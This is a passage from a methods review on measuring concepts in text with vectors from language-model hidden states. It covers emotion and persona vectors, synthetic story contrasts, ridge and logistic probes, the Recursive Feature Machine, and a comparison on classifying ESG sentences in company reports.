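2. Run each story through the model under study and average the hidden states at one layer, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. Average the results for each emotion, then subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
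4. Remove variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Run PCA on the hidden states of emotionally neutral dialogues, keep enough components to cover half of their variance, and subtract each emotion vector's projection onto those components.

If p is one of the neutral components, scaled to length 1, the last step subtracts the part of v that lies along p, leaving v − (v · p)p. For example, if v is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), and differences along the second axis no longer affect the score. In Gemma, this step removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion vectors. It assumes that emotion plays little part in how neutral dialogues differ. If they differed in friendliness, the step would remove some of the friendliness from the vector for "kind".

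The ban on naming the emotion stops the vector from simply detecting that name. Hollowell read 300 of the new stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None used the forbidden word.

The main published results concern how the vectors relate to one another. In a PCA of the 171 vectors, the first component ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, a dimension psychologists call valence. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, positions on the component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. So the vectors are arranged much as people would arrange the emotions, but they may still score documents incorrectly.

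Hollowell's search of 47,274 web and chat documents is more relevant to scoring. The top passages for each emotion generally fit it, but the highest-scoring token often did not. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53 per cent), that token was a numeral, punctuation mark, blank space or function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66 per cent of the time, so the vectors do better than chance. Still, a patent for a combustion engine was among the top results for both "desperate" and "surprised". With these vectors, a score based on one token is much riskier than an average over a passage.

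The search also showed that some of the vectors differ very little. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 top passages. Hollowell describes the whole fear family, at the top of the scale, as "a single racing-heart detector". These vectors would be of little use for distinguishing text that expresses fright from text that expresses terror.

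### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tracked character traits in language models by contrasting answers given under opposed system prompts. One prompt encourages a trait such as flattery, and the other discourages it. The model answers questions under both prompts, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets of answers.

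A judge model checks that the answers contrast. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which built a vector for altruism, had the judge rate each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extended the method to 240 traits and kept the traits with at least ten pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more. LLM-Measure has no such check, so a prompt that fails to produce a contrast still contributes to its vector.

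The check can leave few examples for some traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) warns that models refuse to act out certain traits, which leaves fewer usable answers and may make those vectors less faithful. The study also provides some evidence that the scores reflect the degree of a trait. A language model wrote system prompts that called for different levels of a trait, and the persona scores rose linearly with the level. But these prompts were instructions, and they may have stated the trait's strength more plainly than a speech or letter would.

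### Feature Stories

The largest collection of matched texts is Feature Stories, which covers 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026, *From Stories to Features*). Most pairs concern the behaviour and safety of AI systems, but others contrast warmth with coldness, formality with casualness, and conformity with independence. For each pair, a person described the contrast in a sentence or two, and language models did the rest for about $500 in total, or 48 cents per pair.

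For each pair of concepts, a generator model wrote a setup with a main character and a situation, then used it to write two stories of 200 to 400 words, one for each pole. The researchers repeated this for ten setups in each of ten genres (including diaries, speeches, news reports and memos), in five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German), with two generators. This produced 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole, and 2,072,000 in all. They computed mean differences in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. As with the emotion vectors, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each story.

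Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a single concept doesn't define a direction. Courage, for example, can be contrasted with cowardice or with recklessness. Each emotion vector compares an emotion with the average of all the others, rather than with a named opposite. Most of the other emotions in the list are negative, so a vector for "calm" would largely point from unpleasant to pleasant, though the researcher may have wanted it to point from anxious to calm. Adding or removing emotions would also change the average, and so the meaning of every vector.

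Their other objection is that the stories for different emotions were written separately, so differences in plot and style can affect the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues balanced the topics by using the same 100 for every emotion, but two stories on the same topic can still have different characters and events unless they also share a setup.

Using a named opposite has its own drawback, because the researcher must decide what the opposite is. The choice is easy for "hawkish", but the opposite of "populist" could be elitist, pluralist or technocratic, and each choice gives a different scale.

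### How many stories a vector needs

A vector can sort stories accurately long before its direction becomes stable. Scherbakov and colleagues built pairs of vectors from separate samples of stories and measured how closely the vectors in each pair agreed. They also tested how well the vectors separated the two poles in stories not used to build them. The ranges below cover the medians for three models.

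| Stories per pole | AUROC on unused stories | Cosine between independent vectors | Cosine predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.47 | – |
| 128 | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| 250, pairs kept together | – | 0.988 to 0.990 | 0.952 to 0.965 |
| 500, pairs kept together | – | 0.994 to 0.995 | 0.976 to 0.982 |

The last column comes from a simple model of sampling error. The model assumes that each estimated vector is the true vector plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true vector. If S is the squared length of the true vector and N/n is the squared length of the error with n stories, the cosine between two estimates is about S / (S + N/n). A cosine of 0.43 at n = 8 means the squared length of the error is 1.3 times that of the true vector. With 16 times as many stories, the squared length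 of the error should be 16 times smaller, which gives the cosine the researchers observed at n = 128.

At 250 and 500 stories, the vectors agree better than the model predicts, with about a quarter of the expected error. Matching probably explains much of this. In the first two rows, the researchers sampled the two poles independently, so a story and its twin rarely appeared together. In the last two, they kept each pair together, so the effects of the setup, genre and language cancelled exactly. If this is the reason, matching reduces the error as much as using four times as many stories would.

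Eight stories are enough to sort texts from opposite poles because those texts lie far apart, so a random error in the direction rarely reverses their order. Documents in the middle of the scale are closer together, so the same error reverses their order more easily. If hidden states varied equally in all directions, scores from two vectors with a cosine of 0.43 would correlate at only 0.43. Real hidden states vary more in some directions than others, so the correlation could be higher or lower. Two researchers with eight stories each could still rank the same documents differently, even if both their vectors had a high AUROC on texts from the poles.

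The number of stories needed also depends on the concept. Vectors take more stories to stabilize when the stories at the two poles use similar words, as with egoism and altruism, or truthfulness and lying. A small pilot can reveal such cases. Across the 1,036 pairs, the AUROC from eight stories per pole had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with how closely vectors from larger samples agreed.

### From one set of stories to another

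To test whether the vectors work on unfamiliar stories, Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or generator at a time, built a vector from the remaining stories, and used it to score the ones left out. They also compared its direction with that of a vector built only from the left-out stories.

| Left out | AUROC on the missing group | Cosine with the group's own vector |
|---|---|---|
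| One language | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| One genre | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| One generator | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.87 |

These AUROCs are almost perfect, but the test is undemanding because the stories are easy to tell apart. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories at the admitting pole and in none at the other. The researchers also built a simple scorer from the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, with no language model. Its median AUROC on held-out English stories was 0.986. The most informative comparisons are those where word frequencies help less, such as egoism and altruism, for which this scorer reached only 0.719.

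Vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the transfer between languages, since a list of English words is useless for scoring a Mandarin diary. But a multilingual model may represent "sorry" and its translations in similar ways, so the researchers tested the role of vocabulary directly for ten concept pairs in Qwen3. They replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, so most of the direction doesn't depend on those words. The lowest cosine was 0.78, for a pair about utilitarian reasoning.

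### Finding examples in real text

Unlike real documents, synthetic stories are written to display a particular concept. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore searched two collections of real text, one of conversations between people and chatbots and one of web pages. They took 128,000 items from each and scored every token by its cosine similarity with each concept vector.

They gave the most weight to each text's highest-scoring tokens. If q₀.₉₀ is the value that 90 per cent of the tokens fall below, the score for the concept pole was

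q₀.₇₅ + 1.5 q₀.₉₀ + 2 q₀.₉₅ + 2.5 q₀.₉₉.

This falls between mean and max pooling, and it lets a long text score high even if only a few of its phrases are relevant. The score for the opposite pole used the lowest-scoring tokens in the same way. For each pole, the researchers kept the 128 texts with the highest scores, the top 0.1 per cent.

They then marked the tokens where each text's cosine was strongest, with a few words on either side, and gave the text to a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, along with the pole each passage was supposed to express. They accepted a text if the judge found that at least one passage clearly expressed the pole it was marked for. Between 49 and 54 per cent of the candidates passed, depending on the model and the collection. Every concept pair had at least one accepted example in each of the three model families, and about nine in ten had at least 64 in one of the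 two collections.

This is good evidence that the vectors can retrieve examples of very different concepts, which is useful to a researcher who wants passages to read. It doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant texts that a search finds. If 5,000 of the web pages show compassion, we can't tell from 64 good examples at the top whether the search found the other 4,936. The search also doesn't test the order of the remaining 99.9 per cent of texts. That order matters for a regression on hawkishness scores, which uses every speech, including those with middling scores.

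The pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many randomly chosen texts the judge would have accepted. For safe and unsafe use of computer memory, probably almost none would pass, so even a few texts passing is impressive. For formality, a large share of ordinary web pages might pass. About half of the candidates failed, so a high score alone doesn't reliably show that a text expresses the concept.

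### Neighbouring concepts

A text can also get a high score because it expresses a similar concept. In Qwen3, the vector from coldness to warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector from indifference to empathy and 0.850 with the one from harm to care. Its median cosine with all the other vectors is only 0.163. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction, so a score is evidence for a concept but does not prove that it is the one present.

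A cosine of 0.943 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. If a hidden state moves one unit along the empathy vector, its warmth score rises by 0.943, almost as much as if it had moved one unit along the warmth vector. The researchers found that, for every concept, the distance between its vector and the nearest neighbouring vector was at least 2.4 times the error in estimating the concept's vector. This shows that the directions differ, but a researcher would still need texts that are warm without being empathetic to test whether the scores distinguish warmth from empathy.

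Much of the overlap comes from a few broad themes. The leading direction in a PCA-style analysis of all 1,036 vectors runs from bad to good and accounts for 23 to 25 per cent of their total squared length in each of the three model families. In Llama, the vector from sabotage to collaboration has a cosine of 0.87 with this direction. Many of these scales therefore partly measure how pleasant or admirable the content is. A researcher who finds that collaborative firms perform better should check whether the general positivity of the text predicts performance equally well.

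### When a different model writes the stories

In the transfer tests, changing the generator shifted the direction more than changing the language or genre did. Sampling error can't explain this, because the vector for a single generator used 500 stories per pole, compared with 200 for a language and 100 for a genre, and so should have been the most precise. Language models evidently portray a concept differently, and a vector captures some of the style of the model that wrote the stories.

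Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, an earlier study of emotion vectors. Both models then read both sets of stories, which separates the writer's influence from the reader's. The researchers looked for valence and arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) in the resulting vectors. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

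| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence was detectable whichever model wrote the stories. Arousal was much stronger with Gemma's stories, even when Apertus processed them, so the difference doesn't arise because each model processes its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily reactions, but did not analyse the texts to check.

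Nine stories per emotion is a small sample, given how unstable the eight-story vectors in Feature Stories were, and noise may have lowered all the arousal figures. But both writers supplied the same number of stories, so sample size alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The arousal figures also depend on which emotions are in the set. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 with all 171 emotions, but a median of only 0.43 with random subsets of 27.

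Someone building a scale can reduce this risk by using stories from several models and checking whether the resulting vectors agree. If a concept appears with one model's stories and nearly vanishes with another's, its scores depend on which model wrote the stories as well as on the documents being scored.

### Scoring legal testimony

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used emotion vectors to evaluate a program that simulates witnesses for lawyers practising depositions (questioning under oath before a trial). They wanted to know whether a simulated witness's emotions rise and fall during questioning as a real witness's do.

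They built 23 emotion vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on 2,875 stories written by Claude Opus 4.5. They followed the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues, including the removal of neutral variation. To check the vectors, they used them to rank the 23 emotions for stories they had set aside. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, clearly better than the 12th expected from guessing. But the top-ranked emotion was often wrong, even for stories written to display a single emotion.

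The researchers then scored each turn in 55 real deposition transcripts from ten witnesses in opioid lawsuits and in 100 simulated depositions based on the same witnesses. They divided each deposition into 20 stages and compared the average course of each emotion in the real and simulated testimony. The mean correlation was 0.148. When they shuffled the stages of the simulated depositions 1,000 times, the correlation never reached that level. The simulated scores covered a narrower range. For one witness, the real scores ran from about 0.05 to 0.30 and the simulated ones from about 0.00 to 0.08.

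The correlation is weak and may not be due to emotion. Depositions tend to open with formalities and move on to contested matters, so the averages for any two sets of depositions could rise and fall together. Shuffling the stages destroys that shared order, so the shuffled baseline is easy to beat. Comparing each simulated witness with the wrong real witness would show whether the simulation follows the individual or just the usual course of a deposition.

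The narrower range could mean that the simulated witnesses are emotionally flat, or it could come from differences in format or answer length. The method averages hidden states from the 50th token of each turn onward. This suits a story of several paragraphs, but many answers in a real deposition are only a few words long, and Vetticaden and colleagues do not say how they handle turns shorter than 50 tokens. They call the analysis a proof of concept rather than a validated measure of how witnesses feel, and propose comparing the scores with human ratings of the witnesses' demeanour.

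## Fitting the direction to labelled texts

A researcher can use human ratings of texts to build a scale as well as to check one. To build one, the researcher records a hidden state for each rated text and looks for the direction that best predicts the ratings.

Labels tie the scale to human judgements of real documents, and they can also settle questions that a short definition leaves open. For example, two people could read the same definition and disagree about whether a company's promise of equal pay concerns how the company is governed or only how it treats its staff. A direction fitted to a few hundred decisions by trained annotators will follow the annotators' answer.

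Fitting a direction to labelled texts often takes less extra labelling than it seems, because anyone testing a label-free scale must compare it with human judgements of some texts, and can fit a direction to part of that sample. The direction may still pick up other differences between the labelled groups.

### Ridge and logistic probes

A linear probe gives each text the score w · h + b, where h is the text's hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant that shifts the zero point. The weights are the concept vector. Training a probe means choosing w and b so that the scores match the labels.

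A ridge probe treats the labels as numbers, such as +1 for hawkish and −1 for dovish, and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖².

The first part adds up the squared differences between the labels and the scores. The second part penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A probe on hidden states needs some penalty because it may have 4,096 weights and only 1,000 labelled texts to fit them with. With more weights than texts, countless choices of w can reproduce every label, and many would do badly on new texts. The penalty favours the choices with small weights.

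A logistic probe converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with the same kind of penalty.

Ridge and logistic regression treat clear cases differently. If an emphatically hawkish speech scores 3, ridge regression counts this as an error of 2, because the target was 1. The same speech has little effect on a logistic regression fit, which depends more on texts near the boundary. But ridge regression accepts graded labels. If annotators rate speeches from 0 to 10, a ridge probe can be fitted to the ratings without first splitting them into two groups.

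### Why a probe and a mean difference diverge

The mean difference also uses labels, but only to compute two averages. A probe's direction also depends on how the hidden states vary among texts with the same label, so it can differ considerably from the mean difference.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first rises with both how hawkish a speech is and how much of it is about prices. The second reflects only the talk about prices, which is equally common in hawkish and dovish speeches. The last three columns show the scores along three directions.

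| Speech | Hidden state | Mean difference, (1, 0) | Ridge with α = 9, (2, −1) | Ridge with α near 0, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish, little about prices | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hawkish, much about prices | (5, 3) | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Dovish, little about prices | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dovish, much about prices | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The mean difference ranks a dovish speech with a lot of talk about prices above a hawkish speech with little, so its AUROC is only 0.75. Both probes rank all the hawkish speeches above the dovish ones. The second coordinate has the same average for hawkish and dovish speeches and can't distinguish them by itself. But the probe with almost no penalty subtracts it, with as much weight as it gives the first coordinate, and this cancels the effect of talk about prices.

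For any two groups with numerical labels, the ridge weights point along

(S + αI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the mean difference, I is the identity matrix and S is the within-group scatter. This matrix records how much the coordinates vary, and how far they move together, among texts with the same label. In the example every entry of S is 9, and the formula gives the direction (9 + α, −9). As α grows, the probe swings from (1, −1) towards (1, 0). A ridge probe with a very heavy penalty is therefore just the mean difference, and a lighter penalty lets it correct for more of the noise.

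Neuroscientists had the same problem when they read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains, following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues, that such weights may reflect correlations among the measurements rather than the underlying sources. Multiplying the covariance matrix of the measurements by the weights gives a vector that describes how the measurements change with the signal. In the example, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0).

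*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies Haufe and colleagues' terms "filter" and "pattern" to concept vectors. The filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a probe finds it. The pattern is the direction in which hidden states move when the concept changes, and the mean difference estimates it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows how the two can differ in a two-dimensional simulation. The concept always moves the simulated activations along the first axis, while the researchers rotate the direction of the noise. As the noise rotates, the classifier's direction (the filter) tilts away from the first axis, but the pattern stays on it.

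The probe scores documents similar to the labelled ones more accurately than the mean difference does, because it cancels noise. That fits the results of Sadeghi and Becker, whose mean differences separated the poles much less well than their best directions did. But the cancellation works only if the noise behaves the same way in new texts. Suppose that in newspaper columns, talk about prices changes only the second coordinate. A hawkish column with a lot of talk about prices then has the hidden state (2, 3), and a dovish column with none has (0, 0). The probe's direction (1, −1) scores them −1 and 0, in the wrong order, while the mean difference scores them 2 and 0.

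The mean difference is also easier to estimate from a small sample. With 4,096 coordinates, S contains more than eight million distinct variances and covariances, which a few hundred texts can estimate only roughly. The penalty reduces the effect of these estimation errors by moving the probe closer to the mean difference.

Which direction is better depends on its use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes a family of directions that shifts from the filter to the pattern as one parameter changes. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern, but the aim there was to specify a concept rather than to classify examples as accurately as possible.

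*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a post from 2023, compared directions for classifying text and for steering a language model. It used pairs of everyday scenarios, labelled by which was more pleasant, and hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression picked the more pleasant scenario in about 83 per cent of test pairs. A direction from the word "Hate" to the word "Love" was correct in about 78 per cent, and random directions in about 60. The logistic direction had low cosine similarity with all the others and was significantly worse for steering in the later layers.

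The authors also removed each direction from the hidden states and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the mean difference reduced the new classifier to near guessing, while removing the logistic direction made no visible difference. They suspected that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, but noise cancellation would produce the same result. In the table above, removing (1, −1) leaves hawkish speeches at (1, 1) and (4, 4) and dovish ones at (0, 0) and (3, 3), so the group averages still differ. Removing (1, 0) leaves only the talk about prices. A direction can therefore score texts well even if it fails at steering and removal.

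### The Recursive Feature Machine

A linear probe assumes that the evidence for a concept grows steadily along one direction. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Science*, 2026) proposed starting with a predictor that doesn't make that assumption and then extracting directions from it. The method, called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), goes through these steps for each layer.

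1. Fit a nonlinear predictor to the labels. The method uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a text's label from how close its hidden state is to that of each labelled text.
2. For every labelled text, calculate the gradient of the prediction, a list that gives how fast the prediction changes as each coordinate of the hidden state rises.
3. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, the outer product, and average these matrices over all the texts.
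4. Use the average matrix to redefine distance, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and fit the predictor again.
5. After several rounds, take the top eigenvectors of the matrix as concept vectors. These are perpendicular directions, in order of their influence on the prediction.

The similarity in step 1 is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where x and z are two hidden states, L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M is the matrix from step 3. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally.

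If there are two coordinates and the gradients at two texts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the first gradient's outer product with itself has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the second's has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average of the two matrices has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). Its top eigenvector points along (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 4.5, and the second points along (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.5, so most of the predictor's sensitivity lies along the direction that the two gradients share.

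A gradient and its negative have the same outer product, so a direction counts as influential even if the prediction rises along it for some texts and falls for others. The sign of each eigenvector is therefore arbitrary. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses the labels to choose the sign, reversing a vector if the projections onto it correlate negatively with the labels.

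Losing the sign also creates a risk for measurement. Suppose the prediction is high at both ends of a direction and low in the middle. The nonlinear predictor can fit this pattern, and the direction will rank as influential. But projection gives a linear score even when the direction came from a nonlinear predictor, so texts with high predictions will get scores at opposite ends of the scale.

To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues project each text onto the vectors from every layer and train a second predictor to combine the projections. They tested this on HaluEval, a set of answers with and without invented facts, using the hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B. When one method was used both to find the vectors and to combine the projections, RFM was 93.8 per cent accurate and logistic regression 93.5 per cent. With only the best layer, logistic regression reached 92.8 per cent and RFM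 91.6 per cent. The unsupervised LAT method reached 77.3 per cent, and GPT-4o, when asked to judge the answers, reached 65.2 per cent. On this test, ordinary supervised probes achieved nearly all of the gain over LAT, and the nonlinear step added little.

RFM helped more in a harder test, in which the researchers applied single-layer directions fitted on question answering to general hallucinations. RFM reached 82.0 per cent, compared with 78.6 for linear regression and 71.0 for logistic regression. Combining layers closed most of that gap too. Linear regression alone then reached 84.0 per cent, and the best version that used RFM reached 84.6.

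### A comparison on company reports

Those benchmarks concern hallucinations and harmful content. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares probes and RFM on a task closer to social science: deciding whether sentences from company reports and news articles are about environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters.

The labelled texts come from an existing dataset with 2,000 sentences for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). Half of these sentences are shared by all three topics and labelled separately for each. Others came from keyword searches, which also return irrelevant sentences, such as one about a "green" traffic light. Three experts labelled every sentence yes or no, and all three agreed on 89.8 per cent of environmental, 92.3 per cent of social and 87.0 per cent of governance sentences.

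The researchers extracted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B, and compared last-token, mean and max pooling. They trained a ridge probe for each layer to score sentences, and a logistic regression to combine the layers' scores. They trained the regression only on scores for sentences left out of the ridge probes' training, because it would otherwise give the probes' scores too much weight.

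For RFM, they calculated the cosine between the last token's hidden state and the concept vector at each layer, then averaged over the layers. They tried the first vector alone and the average of the top five. To get the model's own answer, they asked it whether the sentence was about the topic and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The baselines were a count of 16 topic words, a topic model, two logistic regressions, and RoBERTa classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. One regression used the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, and the other used the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model built to turn texts into vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges over the four language models. The first row was calculated from the label counts.

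| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 |
| Counting 16 topic words | 77.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Topic model | 77.7 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Word and phrase frequencies | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Own answer | 86.4 to 93.0 | 80.4 to 83.6 | 75.6 to 84.2 |
| First RFM vector | 89.2 to 93.6 | 81.8 to 86.8 | 77.0 to 84.6 |
| Embedding model | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
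| Linear probe | 94.3 to 95.1 | 91.5 to 92.2 | 85.9 to 86.3 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The best probes came within 0.6 points of the fine-tuned classifiers on environmental sentences, 1.2 on social ones and 3.3 on governance ones, without any change to the language model. With a different pooling rule, the best governance probe reached 86.4 per cent. For each model and topic, the probe took a median of 43 minutes on three to five consumer graphics cards.

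But the embedding model did just as well on two of the topics. Its accuracy on governance was lower, though its AUROC there was 0.918, slightly above the 0.913 of the best probe in the main comparison. It found most of the governance sentences but also flagged many others, which suggests the problem was more the cut-off than the ranking. For topics of this kind with labelled texts, an embedding model with logistic regression is a strong alternative to recording hidden states from a chat model.

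Word frequencies were a strong baseline too. On governance, they came within a point of the best probe and had a higher AUROC than any RFM version. They were 6.8 points behind on environmental sentences and 5.7 behind on social ones, so the hidden states clearly helped there.

### Why the probe beat the concept vectors

The table slightly favours the probe over RFM because the probe's figures come from cross-validation, which trains on 1,600 sentences at a time, while RFM was trained on 1,000. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore trained both on the same 1,000 sentences and tested them on the same 500. The probe was still more accurate than the first RFM vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average. The difference was statistically significant in five of the twelve after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging five RFM vectors was less accurate than using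 the first alone in nine of the twelve.

This doesn't show that ridge regression finds better directions than RFM, because the two methods also combined the layers differently. The probe learned a weight for each layer, while the RFM score weighted all layers equally, including any that carried little information about the topic. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a predictor to combine the layers, which improved their results. The probe could also use whichever pooling rule worked best on 500 validation sentences, while RFM always used the last token. Comparing the estimators alone would require the same pooling and the same way of combining layers for both.

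Some of the errors may be in the labels. The annotators labelled a sentence about directors' legal duty to disclose conflicts of interest as not about governance, but the RFM vectors gave it a high governance score. The annotators labelled a sentence about inclusive culture and equal pay as governance, but the vectors gave it a low score. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest having new experts relabel such sentences before deciding whether the label or the score is wrong.

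### Does the model know more than it answers?

On the same 500 test sentences, the probe beat the model's own answer on both accuracy and AUROC in all twelve combinations. The average advantage was 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC. The accuracy difference was significant in nine combinations and the AUROC difference in eight. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that does not appear in the model's response.

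Part of the accuracy gap between the probe and the model's own answer comes from the cut-off. For Llama on environmental sentences, the probe was 7.4 points more accurate, but its AUROC was only 0.014 higher. Llama's own answer ranked the sentences nearly as well as the probe did, but its cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. A few labelled sentences could have corrected that. On social and governance sentences, the AUROC gaps were larger, from 0.025 to 0.095, and a better cut-off would not have closed them.

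Even there, the probe had learned from 1,000 labels, which gave it information about what the annotators meant by governance, while the model had no labelled examples and only a sentence or two of definition. The word-frequency classifier, which has no knowledge of language beyond what it learns from the labelled sentences, was more accurate than all four models' own answers on both social and governance sentences, and had a higher AUROC as well. Labels alone can therefore produce this kind of advantage, without any hidden knowledge in the model. A fairer test would show the model some labelled examples before asking for its answer.

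The models' own answers were also tuned less than the probes and RFM. Hazenoot and colleagues chose the prompt templates for the probes and for RFM from two to nine candidates per model and topic, but asked all four models the same yes-or-no question for each topic. The Qwen models also had to answer with thinking mode switched off. The results therefore show that a labelled probe is better than a quick, untrained answer from the same model. This finding is useful, but narrower than the researchers' conclusion.

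The study also does not test label-free methods such as LLM-Measure, because both the probe and RFM learned from labelled sentences. Their success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that a contrast made without labels would find it.

### What the template changes

A probe can partly make up for a poor prompt template. Hazenoot and colleagues tested seven templates on the governance sentences with three of the models. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst template was 7 to 9 points for the RFM vectors, 3 to 5 for the last-token probe and 0.6 to 2.4 for the mean-pooled probe.

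Accuracy differed most between templates that defined governance and templates that didn't. With Qwen-3-8B, the first RFM vector was 76.4 per cent accurate with the bare sentence and 85.4 per cent with the best definition. The last-token probe's accuracy rose from 82.6 to 85.8 per cent. A definition probably makes the model represent the concept strongly at the end of the prompt, whereas a probe can also learn to use weaker representations of it.

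Smaller edits to the template had less effect. Changing the ending from "Answer:" to an instruction to reason step by step and then give a final answer changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but by up to 5.6 points for the RFM vectors on Gemma. The best template also varied between models.

The search for templates makes the probe look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers compared candidate templates on all 2,000 sentences, including the ones they later used for testing. But the probe's lead over RFM doesn't depend on this. When both used the same template, the last-token probe was more accurate than the first RFM vector in 20 of 21 comparisons and more accurate than the average of five vectors in all 21.

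### Share of sentences or strength of language?

These results all concern yes-or-no labels, but a researcher who wants a scale needs to know whether a higher score means more of the concept. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this by assembling ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences about the topic, for every k from 0 to 10. They made 30 paragraphs for each k, or 330 per topic, scored each as if it were a single sentence, and calculated the rank correlation between the scores and k. The "selected" probe below used the pooling rule with the highest validation accuracy on single sentences.

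| Method | All paragraphs | Mixed paragraphs only (k from 1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Selected probe | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Average of five RFM vectors | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

The scores rise with k for every method, model and topic. This is encouraging because none of the methods was trained on mixed paragraphs. The second column is a harder test because it leaves out paragraphs that are entirely on or off the topic.

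Mean pooling was likely to do well here. With a linear score, scoring the average hidden state gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The researchers used the probe's log-odds, which keep the score linear even after the second stage combines the layers. If tokens in governance sentences tend to score high, a paragraph's score rises as those sentences take up more of it.

Pooling may also explain much of the gap between the probe and RFM. In the five of twelve combinations where the selected probe used the last token, as RFM did, the probe had the higher correlation in three and RFM in two. For long documents on mixed topics, choosing mean pooling may matter more than choosing between a probe and RFM.

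The test measures the share of sentences on a topic, not their intensity. A sentence that mentions a board meeting and one that accuses the board of bribery both add one to k. Similarly, counting the hawkish sentences in a central bank's speech wouldn't measure how hawkish they are. A speech with one demand for an immediate, large rate rise might be more hawkish than a speech with five mild remarks about inflation, but it would get a lower count.

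ESG topics also have no opposite, so a governance scale runs from sentences that aren't about governance to sentences that are, not from good governance to bad. To check degrees of hawkishness, researchers would need speeches that people had rated or ranked by how hawkish they were. Hazenoot and colleagues note that current ESG datasets have only yes-or-no labels, and they leave testing against graded labels to future work.

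### How many labels a probe needs

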